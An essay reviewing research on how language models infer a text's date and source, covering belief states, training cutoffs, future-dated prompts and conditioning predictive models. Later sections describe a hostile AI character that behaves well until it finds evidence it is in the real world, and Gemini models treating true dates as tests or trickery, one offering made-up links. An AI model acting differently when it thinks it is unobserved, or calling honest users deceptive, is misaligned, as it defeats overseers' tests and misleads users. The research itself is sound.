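Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token prediction. They then looked for a linear map from the network's activity to the correct beliefs. Distances between beliefs in the network closely matched the true distances (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The network was trained only to predict the next token, yet it also represented distinctions that matter only for later tokens.

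In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues prompted six ready-made language models with long strings of letters from 40 such machines and found similar structure. At the best layer, a linear map recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the belief in the network's activity with another, the predictions moved towards those the new belief implies. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect.

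That is good evidence that the models use something closely related to the belief state, but their predictions were typically only about as accurate as a rule that looks at the last three to five letters. The predictions also took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, whereas a headline has about ten words. And the researchers could not establish whether the information beyond what is needed to predict the next token affects later predictions.

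*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real prose. A language model wrote the text while a hidden setting with eight possible values influenced its word choice. The setting changed about every 20 tokens. Jerpelea trained a small network on this text and could recover the correct beliefs about the setting from the network's activity with an R² of 0.49. The readout identified the current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an exact calculation. A control network, trained on text in which the same eight values could follow one another in any order, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the setting's current effect on word choice, and little from having learned how the setting changes.

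A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a model recommends one of three flights after seeing which flights a traveler chose before. Without fine-tuning, Google's Gemma 2 9B matched an exact Bayesian assistant's recommendations about as often as random guessing would. Training on the traveler's true choices raised the match rate to 69%, and training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. The model trained on true choices contained more information about the traveler's preferences than its recommendations reflected.

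### One model of the world, or many habits

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a capable predictor has to model more than a text's author, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect diminishing returns, so the predictor would model the author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant events only roughly. Their argument is about what would improve prediction, and there is much less direct evidence that models have a unified world model than that they have belief states. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes testing for a world model by giving a model small new tasks whose answers depend only on the state of the supposed world, then examining how it extends them to new inputs. Likewise, a model that has inferred that a page is from 2050 should use that date throughout, including for verb tenses and the author's age. Base models may not be consistent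 even about the present, since they can have two notions of the current year.

A language model can instead be described as a loose collection of heuristics. A base model could favor the prompt explanation of the alignment headline without calculating any priors or likelihoods, because similar headlines often appear near phrases like "Write a news article about" in its training data. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) finds that models' log-probabilities correlate with simple measures, such as how often a word follows the few before it and how close its meaning is to the context. The older models that wrote "cabbages" after "vegetarians", whether or not the vegetarians were real, fit this description well.

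Hubinger and colleagues reply that any such account must at least cover induction heads, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. This requirement is easy to meet, because copying is also a heuristic.

On familiar text, learned associations and Bayes' rule give largely the same predictions. Training rewards an association to the extent that it improves prediction, so the best possible associations for "The patient presented with" give the same odds for the next word as Bayes' rule. Feder and Urbanke give a similar explanation of their own networks, in which one part gathers statistics such as counts and another learns to turn them into a forecast.

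A model that follows Bayes' rule and one with habits that each respond to a single cue would behave differently when a prompt combines familiar cues in a new way. Suppose a page has a newspaper's name at the top and its slogan underneath. Anyone faking the page would copy both, so once the name is there, the slogan adds little evidence that the page is real. The model with separate habits would count the same evidence twice. Training does little to correct such errors on very rare kinds of page, because the loss is an average over all documents, and one document in a billion barely affects it. Prompts that describe a solved alignment problem or a two-thousand-year ban on AI research are at least that rare.

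## Documents dated after a model's training data ends

A single line at the top of a page can make a prompt very rare, and the forum page dated 2050 is the simplest example. If the model infers that the page is real and that the data-collection process will pick it up in 2050, its continuation is a forecast. If it infers that somebody wrote the page before the training cutoff and gave it a false date, it predicts what Hubinger and colleagues call a counterfactual present, a version of today in which this page exists.

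### Why a false date is the easier explanation

A large text collection contains many real newspapers from 1984, as well as George Orwell's 1949 novel set in that year. Given a page dated April 1984, a model has to judge whether it is journalism or fiction, and journalism is usually more likely. No page dated April 2050 in the collection was written by a reporter at that time, so a model can treat every date after its cutoff as invented without making mistakes in training.

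A model could also learn a simpler rule, that a text dated in a certain year comes from that year. Nearly all dated documents fit this rule, so it would add little to the training loss, and it would lead the model to forecast. Hubinger and colleagues see some support for forecasting in the spread of dates, because a model trained on documents from many years should not assign a very low probability to later documents being added. Developers also sometimes train a model on text up to 2021 and then continue with text from 2022, which is some evidence that documents can come from after the bulk of the model's data. But if the model has learned that data collection has a strict end date, it will assign zero probability to a later document being real.

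Whether a model treats a future date as genuine can depend heavily on the probability it gives to real documents from that year. Suppose, for illustration, that one document in ten million is a present-day text with a 2050 date at the top. If the model gives a chance of one in a billion that a document comes from 2050 and has such a date, the odds are 100 to 1 that the date is false. If it instead gives a chance of one in 100,000, the odds are 100 to 1 that the date is genuine.

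Hubinger and colleagues are agnostic about whether it is better for a model given a future date to forecast the future or to predict a counterfactual present. A true forecast of 2050 might include text written by powerful and hostile AIs. But a model that only predicts the present is limited to work that someone could plausibly produce now, and is likely to respond to a request for anything better with fiction. They think developers could train models to forecast, for example by labeling documents with their dates.

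### Early observations of GPT-3.5

In early 2023, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that the models of the time mostly predicted counterfactual presents. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present, even when explicitly told to write from a future date. The researchers also asked text-davinci-002, an early GPT-3.5 model, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an excerpt with an earlier date but rejected the same excerpt when it was dated after 2022, even if nothing else in the text pointed to a particular year.

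Those answers suggest that the model took later dates as a sign of fiction, but others do not fit. The model could reject an article dated 2050 and accept it again when it was dated 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections when it was dated to odd-numbered years, which have no midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. The model was not comparing dates with content very carefully, so its verdicts on articles dated 2050 are weaker evidence that it took later dates as a sign of fiction. It was also not a base model, and judging an article is a different task from continuing it.

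The researchers concluded only weakly that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. An earlier draft added a future date to the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". They replaced the date with "ARC Technical Report" in the published version, after their tests of future dates convinced them that the date's effect was not clearly real.

### The year a model implies and the year it states

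Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the current year implied by a model's predictions without asking the model for a judgment. A base model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was" or "were", and "In 2040 there" with "will", "is" or "are". The researchers tried every year from 1950 to 2050, and the five words together received over 90% of the probability on average. The implied year is the first for which "was" and "were" together are less probable than the other three words combined.

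Across the 13 base models, the implied year was on average 0.85 years from the cutoff, and it could fall before or after it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, both have training data ending in December 2023, but the implied year was 2022 for Llama and 2024 for OLMo. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, but the implied date for the same OLMo model was then January 2029.

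With no other clue, a base model writes as if the current date were roughly the end of its training data. This default seems to come more from word associations than from reasoning about time. The researchers counted how often "In [year] there" came before each tense in samples of OLMo 2's training data. The counts alone implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The 1-billion-parameter model implied 2021 and 2023 after the same stages.

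The effect disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. After "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to the 2026 Games, the OLMo models still favored the past tense, as they did for other events after their cutoff. The digits themselves seem to matter most. The researchers found a direction in OLMo 2 7B's internal activity that controls the tense. In the early layers, they could usually change the tense by copying in the value along that direction from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "732 - 1 + 1789 is", where it is not a year.

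A base model gives no clear answer when asked for the current year. Across ten prompts, such as a story that begins "The year is", the base version of OLMo 2 1B gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and typically gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. After fine-tuning on dialogues, it answered 2023 to every prompt, typically with a probability of 60%. Shifting all the years in the dialogues by a fixed amount, such as 200 years, shifted the stated year with them. A model therefore gets its implied year from pre-training but acquires a stable stated year only in later training.

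A prompt can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tenses imply. The researchers fine-tuned one version of OLMo 2 1B on dialogues that included a line giving the current year. They then tested it on each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 by putting "The current year is", followed by the target year, in the system prompt, the standing instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. The model stated the target year 94.6% of the time, but the year its tenses implied matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. When the prompt gave the year as 2223, the model stated 2223 but used tenses that implied 2023.

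Results for other chat models varied widely:

| Chat model | Stated year matches the prompt | Implied year matches the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with a date line | 94.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

With prompting, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's implied year matched the target for about half of the targets. Editing the small OLMo model's weights worked better. One kind of edit brought its implied year to within six years of each of eight targets, but its stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023.

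The cutoff result comes from base models, but all the prompting results come from chat models, so they don't show what a base model does with a page dated 2050, where the date is part of the document and not an instruction. One could test this by putting "In 2045 there" in the body of such a page and checking the tense of the next word. "Will" would show that the model had not used the date. "Was" would be harder to interpret, because it fits both a page written in 2050 and a novel set then.

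### Asking a model to forget recent years

Researchers often want to test language models' forecasting on events whose outcomes are already known, so they instruct a model to answer as if its training had ended earlier. The results are also relevant to prompts with future dates, because they can show whether a date in a prompt changes the assumptions behind the model's answers.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested whether three chat models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, could follow instructions to answer as if their training data ended earlier. On direct questions about facts that had changed, such as who was president of the United States, the models switched to the earlier answer about 82.5% of the time. With words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", the success rate was about 70%. It fell to about 19.2% on questions about the indirect consequences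 of later events. For example, a model answering as if its data ended in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 had not yet happened.

A model can withhold a fact and still use its consequences. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% and OpenAI's o3 on about half.

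The low figure for the other models also depends on the choice of questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, gave GPT-4o one of the same instructions but used only questions that all their models answered correctly without it. GPT-4o succeeded on 57% of them by the original scoring rule, compared with 14% in the earlier study. It scored 50.5% under a stricter rule that requires the right answer for the earlier date. This rose to 66.4% when the model first restated its cutoff and recalled a relevant fact from before it. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead reduced the score to 25.1%, perhaps because the model's reasoning brought up later events.

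A model's knowledge can also affect its answers without appearing in them. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine chat models questions from forecasting tournaments and told them to use only information from before January 1, 2023. Some questions had been settled before every model's training cutoff, and others after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models would have predicted both groups about equally well, but it removed only 48% of the difference in performance between the groups. When the models wrote out their reasoning, about 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, so reading them would rarely have revealed the problem.

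Because the later questions might have been harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions, all settled in the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data covered most or all of this period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, so the difference probably comes from what DeepSeek-V3.2 had already seen. The study also found larger gaps for models trained to reason at length, although such models had done better on the Olympics type of question, so a model that gives the right answer for 2018 can still use later knowledge when it forecasts.

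A date in a prompt changes the explicit statements in a chat model's text more easily than the assumptions behind them. A chat model asked to write from 2050 may therefore produce a page that mentions 2050 throughout but otherwise reflects the 2020s. A base model has better material to imitate for a past date, since its training data include pages written in 2018 by people who didn't know a pandemic was coming, but no pages written in 2050.

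### Weather reports for 2050

A model that accepts a future date as genuine might still describe present conditions. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, imagine asking a language model for BBC weather reports for London in 2050. The model might repeat the temperatures in reports from 2023. Or it might keep the format of those reports but raise the temperatures, drawing on scientific papers that predict a warmer climate. A warm report would not prove that the model was forecasting, since anyone faking a report from 2050 would probably make it warm too. Many reports together would be better evidence, because a forecast of 1°C of warming would still include many days of drizzle, while fiction writers might prefer heat waves.

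The London reports are an illustration. In the actual experiment, Meinke and Evans fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 base model on 300 invented reports that became steadily rainier from January to October. The training data had no reports for November or December, but some versions included statements such as "Almost all days in November were sunny". Without the statements, the model's predictions for the missing months fell between those for October and January. The statements moved the predictions in the right direction, but only by about as much as a change from a 20% to a 26% chance of rain.

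Another version used years instead of months, which makes it more like the 2050 example. Even years were mostly sunny and odd years mostly rainy. The models continued this pattern into years they had not seen in fine-tuning, but statements about particular years had no measurable effect. The predictions also became erratic around 2020, unless the researchers chose a range of dates that avoided that year. They suspect this is because GPT-3's original training data ended around then.

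These results suggest that a model of this kind would predict much the same weather for London in 2050 as in 2023, regardless of what the climate papers predict. In a similar experiment on the gender of teachers in different countries, such statements had surprisingly little more influence on a model with 175 billion parameters than on one with 0.4 billion. All these models are old, and the researchers tested only answers given without written reasoning. A current model that reasons first could recall the climate projections and apply them.

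### A model trained on text from before 1931

A model trained only on old text can be tested on later events that are already on record, whereas a forecast of 2050 can't be checked yet. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, along with a chat version. They measured the model's surprisal on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a text. Dividing it by the text's length gives bits per byte, which makes long and short descriptions comparable.

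The average surprisal rises for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. The rise is expected, since the world grows less like the one in the training data. The plateau may occur because the model's knowledge of 1930 is of little use for predicting anything after the 1960s. English grammar and the usual style of news summaries still help, as much with a description from 2000 as with one from 1970. Words and names that did not exist in 1930 probably also add to the surprisal.

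Other models show a similar rise. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several historical models and one modern model predict text from before and after their cutoffs. The base version of talkie needs 1.41 times as many bits per byte for the later text. The ratio is 1.42 for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, whose cutoff is in 2023, and as low as 1.19 for one of the historical models.

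Changes in writing style can cause part of such a rise in surprisal. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840, reduces this problem by using annals that cover years before and after the cutoff but were all compiled after it, so the style stays roughly the same while the events change. The study also divides the model's surprisal by that of a modern model, because some passages are hard for any model to predict.

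High surprisal on a text about 1960 shows that the model gave the text low probability, but not whether it treats the text as a real document or an invention. Researchers could test this more directly by giving talkie the top of a newspaper page dated 1955 and comparing its continuations with real newspapers from that year and with stories from the 1920s set in the future. If talkie wrote about personal airships and food pills, it would be predicting a writer from the period of its training data. Even if it were predicting a real 1955 newspaper, it would get much about that year wrong, so the researchers would have to look at the kinds of mistakes as well as their number.

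### Where the data really end

Some text from after 1930 got into talkie's training data, even though Levine and colleagues filtered the collection for anachronisms. The model can name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such leaks can come from modern documents with wrong dates, or from old books with later introductions and footnotes. They probably make the rise in surprisal smaller than it would be with clean data. They also give the model a few examples of later text in its training data, which are slight evidence that a later date is genuine.

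The cutoffs of ordinary models are also blurred. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated them by measuring how well models predict dated news articles. For several models, predictions began to worsen with articles from early 2020, when the last web crawl in their data ended. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that the method's estimates from a different set of texts were off by an average of 2.71 years across their 13 base models. The method put the cutoff of OLMo 2 7B at September 2018, although the model's data run to December 2023. One reason is that recent web crawls contain a lot of old text, so a model's training data may include far more copies of an older version of a page than of the current one.

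*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked chat models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two such drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, while the company gives its cutoff as January 2025. The model declined to answer 47% of the questions about the time between the drops, so some of the apparent ignorance may be caution learned in later training. The answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were much worse about events after September 2023, though OpenAI gives a cutoff in mid-2024 and the model's own output gives September 2021.

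The training cutoff stated in a prompt can affect what a model appears to know. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, which has an official cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered November 15. Paleka and colleagues can't rule out a lucky guess, because in October the press was already discussing a possible visit.

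If a model's training data thin out gradually, a page dated a month or two after the official cutoff may resemble a few real pages in the collection. Those pages are some evidence that the date is real, but there is no such evidence for a page dated 2050. Chat models regularly encounter dates between these two, because people use them for months or years after their cutoff. The true date is then later than almost all of the training data, and in a case that van Adrichem and colleagues cite, a chat model treated the true date as a trick.

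## When the likeliest explanation is that someone wrote a prompt

A base model that treats a 2050 date as false still has to account for the page. A novelist could have written it, but so could someone who wanted to see how a language model would continue it. Hubinger and colleagues worry that if a text is improbable enough, a model will favor the prompt explanation over a real event. They make the case briefly, and it rests on four premises:

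1. The training data contain prompts that people wrote for language models.
2. The text is very unlikely to have arisen naturally, for example from a journalist reporting a real event.
3. Someone writing a prompt could easily have produced it.
4. The model predicts what would come next from the source that best explains the text.

The model therefore continues the prompt rather than describing the intended world. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it might write what people would have typed if they had made the prompt longer.

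Suppose the prompt is: "Researchers solve AI alignment problem. GENEVA, Monday: A team of eleven researchers announced today that it has solved the AI alignment problem. The method works as follows." Here are two invented continuations:

| If the report is genuine | If the page is a prompt |
|---|---|
| "The team starts with a small model whose reasoning people can check in full. That model trains a slightly larger one, and a proof limits how far their goals can differ." | "Describe the method in about 500 words for readers with no technical background. Quote two outside experts, and don't mention any real companies." |

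The text on the right may be an excellent prediction, but it's useless to someone who wanted the method. Fine-tuning a model to impose the condition doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to ask the model a question, and it may continue the question instead of answering it.

GPT-3 did something similar with an ordinary request. In an example from OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, GPT-3 responded to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This confirms that a predictor can continue a prompt with more prompt, but it doesn't show that improbability causes this, since the request isn't improbable. The request looks like part of a list of exercises, which GPT-3 continued. OpenAI also picked the example to show the advantages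 of a newer model.

### Who writes such texts

Training data gathered from the recent web almost certainly contain prompts, because people share them in papers, tutorials and forum posts. Talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, had hardly any in its training data. Its predictions after a strange request would have to be based on some other explanation for the text, perhaps that it is a school exercise.

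Hubinger and colleagues expect the data to include prompts together with models' outputs, which complicates their conclusion. If a prompt usually appears with a reply below it, a model that assigns full probability to the text being a prompt may still produce the article about the eleven researchers, as a prediction of what another language model would write. The user then gets an article that looks right but is an AI's invention rather than a prediction of the intended world.

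As with the winning lottery ticket in the newspaper, a rare text is evidence of a prompt only if prompt writers are more likely than genuine sources to produce it.

A prompt writer might not readily produce the text. Most people ask language models for help with things like emails and code, and few of their prompts look like a newspaper page from 2050. But researchers have published many of the prompts for this scheme. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* prints the interview with Alice and the history of the two-thousand-year ban in full, and later models may well have trained on that post. A model given the words "I am Alice, the world's best alignment researcher" could recognize a known prompt without estimating how improbable Alice is. Publishing such a prompt therefore makes it less useful with future models.

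### Knowing about the prompt and answering anyway

The argument depends most on its last premise. A person can know that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and that they are being asked a question, and still give a sensible answer about what the newspapers would have printed if he had won. Likewise, a model could be certain that it is being prompted and still predict what would follow if the text were real.

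Hubinger and colleagues describe two generalizations, meaning two ways a model could extend what it learned in training to its later use:

- In the intended generalization, the model treats the text as a condition and predicts what its "camera", the data-collection process, would most likely show given that text.
- In the unwanted generalization, the model predicts what would come next in the prompt itself.

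Training may do little to favor predicting the document's next words over predicting the next words the camera shows, or vice versa. Every training text came through the camera, so during training these are the same words. They can differ when someone supplies a text that never went through the camera. Which prediction the model learned to make depends on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

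Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain about these biases, but they consider the intended generalization at least plausible. They think a predictor could fairly easily understand that someone is asking it about a condition, and still output the continuation that would be most likely if that condition occurred in its training data. This is a good reason to think that a capable model *could* do so, but a weaker reason to think that training would produce a model that does.

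*Conditioning Predictive Models* expects that whether a model infers that a user wrote the prompt will depend on what the model takes its "camera" to be, meaning the source of the data it predicts. The camera might be the specific physical process that produced its training data over a certain period. A model that predicts this process has no reason to predict what a user will type next. But a model might instead have learned to predict any stream of data, anywhere, that matches what it has seen so far. It would then predict the user's typing as one more stream, whether the prompt was strange or ordinary. A strange prompt would only make it easier to recognize that the stream is a user's typing.

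Even a model with the intended generalization might favor the prompt explanation, because the data collection process it predicts also picks up prompts. Hubinger and colleagues note that such a model might treat a database of prompts as the most likely place for the text on the internet, and predict the next entry. In the earlier calculation for the alignment headline, for example, the priors described documents in a training collection, so a model could give the prompt explanation 62.5% while generalizing exactly as intended. To deal with this, developers would have to remove prompts from the training data, or users would have to add a condition that rules out the database.

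The last premise is also too strong because it treats the model as committed to one explanation. In the headline example, about one continuation in eighteen would still read like a true report. Someone who could recognize those continuations could find one by generating more text. This becomes impractical if the share falls to one in a million, and it never helps anyone distinguish a true report from well-written fiction.

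### Checking is easier than forging

One could also try to keep the model from noticing that it is being prompted, for example by filtering out unconvincing prompts or adding a date and web address. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that this would work, because some properties of the world are fundamentally easier to check than to produce. Their example is the factorization of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. Nobody has found the primes, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying them.

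A smaller number of the same kind shows how easy this is. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors of the 270-digit number of that name. Weis found them with Anthropic's Claude on September 19, 2026. The factors end in 919 and 489. Multiplying these endings gives 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can multiply the complete factors in far less than a second.

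Despite rumors in late November that RSA-2048 had been broken, it was still unbroken on December 1, 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question. The site estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896 with the best-known method for ordinary computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that social media claims about RSA were false and that Anthropic's new results concerned lattice-based encryption, which works differently. Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that RSA-2048 had been cracked, but Paganini (2026), in *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim*, found no public evidence for it. Because anyone can write that RSA-2048 has been broken, such a claim is weaker evidence than the factors, which only someone who had broken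 it could publish.

A prompt set in a future where someone has factored RSA-2048 can't include the correct factors, because the prompt's writer doesn't know them. If it includes wrong ones, a sufficiently capable model could multiply them and infer that the text is fake. Today's base models probably can't do this multiplication internally before predicting the next word, so the example applies only to more powerful predictors.

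The writer could leave the factors out, and the model would then average over what they might be. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the omission could reveal the prompt, because the missing information is what would be hard to fake. How much it reveals depends on how often genuine pages include that information. If one genuine page in ten printed the factors, their absence would reduce the odds that the page is genuine by only 10%. If 99 in 100 did, the odds would fall a hundredfold. Newspapers seldom print 300-digit numbers, so leaving out the factors may do little harm, but an alignment textbook that left out its proofs would be more suspicious.

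Jermyn's stronger prompt for Alice has this weakness. In it, Alice has solved 47 open problems, and three proof-checking programs and seven respected researchers have confirmed the solutions. The prompt can't include the proofs, since nobody has them yet. Jermyn suggests starting the interview by asking Alice for some of the proofs and checking them. That would test the model's answers but wouldn't make the prompt more convincing.

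The same difficulty arises when a model continues its own text, as it does whenever it generates more than one token. If the model is better at writing realistic text than at recognizing fakes, it won't detect that its own text is fake. Hubinger and colleagues think recognizing fakes is probably easier, though they acknowledge the opposite may be true for some kinds of problem.

### Characters who suspect a simulation

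A prompt can also make a character in the predicted text suspicious. Even if the model treats the interview with Alice as real, it might predict that an intelligent Alice would wonder whether her world is a simulation. A model that infers that the interview is a prompt might abandon it and write another instruction, while a suspicious Alice would go on answering questions, perhaps more cautiously.

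Jermyn had to allow for this when designing situations to expose a hostile AI. In the first version, humanity has committed to giving control of all military hardware and manufacturing to any superhuman AI that passes a certain test, even though this would leave people much worse off. If the AI, Alice, is hostile, she should come forward and accept. But she might find the offer so improbable that she concludes she is in a simulation and declines.

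In the next version, only the leaders of one country make the offer, and the AI must help destroy another country in return. Jermyn deliberately gives no reason for the conflict. The final version says little more than that a superhuman AI has opportunities that harm people and are more rewarding than harmless ones. Each added detail gives Alice another chance to notice something wrong, while the model will fill any gap with the most probable details. Jermyn thought that if the model of the world was good, Alice would not always be able to tell that something was wrong, but noted that this depends heavily on the model staying good under any condition.

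A character may suspect that it is in a simulation even if its world is consistent. Hubinger and colleagues imagine people running a company by simulating an interview with a successful chief executive such as Bill Gates. The simulated Gates might realize from the questions that his answers are being used to run a company. In another case, people agree to ignore a predictor's output if a random number generator produces a particular number, and a researcher conditions the predictor on that number coming up. If the number had a one-in-a-million chance, the people in the predicted world see a result that is a million times as likely in a simulation built around it as in reality.

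Characters who suspect they are in a simulation are often harmless. Some real people believe they live in one, and an accurate predictor should predict that belief. Hubinger and colleagues worry about characters who get evidence that real people would not have and act on it to influence the world outside the simulation. The model could prevent its characters from noticing inconsistencies, but its predictions might then become less accurate.

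*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* considers a hostile AI character that behaves well until it finds evidence that it is acting in the real world, such as the factors of RSA-2048. A prompt could say that somebody knows the factors, which a character could easily believe. But a character that can be fooled about this may also have poor judgment about other things, and there are too many possible checks to prepare for each one. The post suggests describing the character as very skeptical that it lives in a simulation. This extra condition may take the predicted world even further from the real one.

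### What developers had to solve anyway

Hubinger and colleagues list the prompt problem as minor because a model that only makes prompts longer is of little use. They expected even developers who didn't care about safety to solve it for commercial reasons. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, had described the same problem in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that predicting the next word is very different from doing what a user wants.

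OpenAI largely solved this problem for ordinary requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how the company fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers written by people, then trained it further using people's rankings of its outputs. The resulting model, InstructGPT, answered the moon-landing request by explaining that people went to the moon. The paper also notes that making a model larger does not in itself make it better at following a user's intent.

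But learning to answer requests is different from learning the intended generalization. Given the headline about the eleven researchers, an assistant can treat it as a request and write the article as a ghostwriter would, without predicting what would be true if the announcement were real. If that satisfies the customer, the commercial pressure ends. The difference can apparently be large, as with the chat models that stated the year given in a prompt but used verb tenses that implied another.

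The success of chat models is also weak evidence about base models. Even for chat models, Hubinger and colleagues name two related dangers that customers may not push developers to fix. A predictor whose prompt includes its own output may start predicting what AIs in general would write, including unsafe ones. It may also begin to account for how its predictions affect the world and choose self-fulfilling ones.

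## Chat models that take the real present for a test

A model trained to answer requests can still misjudge where a text comes from, even when the text is true. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it a day early. When Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025, it accused him of trickery and gaslighting. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* adds that it repeatedly dismissed attempts to prove the date. Once it could search the web, it accepted the year and apologized.

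Karpathy's date was true, so the model's explanation for it was wrong, whereas nobody can yet check what a model infers about a page from 2050. Treating every date after the cutoff as invented doesn't hurt a model's performance in training, but it is a bad rule for a chat model, because a user who honestly states today's date will always give one after the cutoff. If 1% of users who mention the date make up a later one and the rest tell the truth, 99% of the post-cutoff dates they give are true, however rare such dates were in the training data.

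Users had reported similar behavior from an earlier Gemini model. In *Time craziness from the past*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes telling Gemini 2.5 that the date was March 29, 2025. The model insisted it was May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". A later post, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes a coding agent that offered made-up links as references for a user's website and then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future.

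Chat models could still mistake the present for a test when they were able to search. In February 2026, one user looked at the reasoning behind several of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, which were mostly correct. Before correctly naming the head of the US Department of War, the model reasoned that news reports from 2026 looked like satire or an alternate reality. When the user asked about a show that the vice president had hosted, it reasoned that the search results were simulated and that the question was testing how it handled invented scenarios. When asked about surprising events of 2026, it considered whether the system clock was wrong and whether the user wanted predictions. The explanations for an improbable headline also included fiction, error and a test, but here the improbable text was ordinary news.

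### Where Gemini's date confusion comes from

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a base model on example prompts paired with responses, which are often written by another model. Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, traces Gemini's date confusion mostly to those responses. The researchers measured the confusion with 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026. The score is the percentage of attempts in which an automatic grader finds doubt that the year is 2026, in the answer or in the reasoning before it.

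After its normal SFT, Gemini 3 Flash expressed such doubts and Olmo 3 did not. To find out why, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data and assembled four sets of responses to them. One set was Olmo's original training responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. The researchers then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set separately.

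The date confusion persisted in models trained on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in those trained on the original Olmo data or on responses from Kimi or GLM. The researchers also gave the 800 prompts directly to the three models that had written new responses, and to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The trained models' scores broadly followed those of the models they had learned from, but were lower. When the researchers mixed Gemini and Olmo responses at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

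They also singled out the 734 prompts for which either the Gemini or the Olmo response mentioned a date:

| Responses to the 734 prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini | Absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini | Present |

Removing the responses that mentioned dates had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing them with another model's responses eliminated it. The researchers suggest that date confusion fits the character conveyed by Gemini's other responses, so the model defaults to it when it has no other examples of how to treat dates. Milder forms of the behavior in the remaining responses could also explain the result. The researchers also replaced responses for 2,327 prompts where a response mentioned possibly being in a simulation. This changed date confusion no more than expected from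 the number of prompts, so talk of simulations in general does not seem to be its main source.

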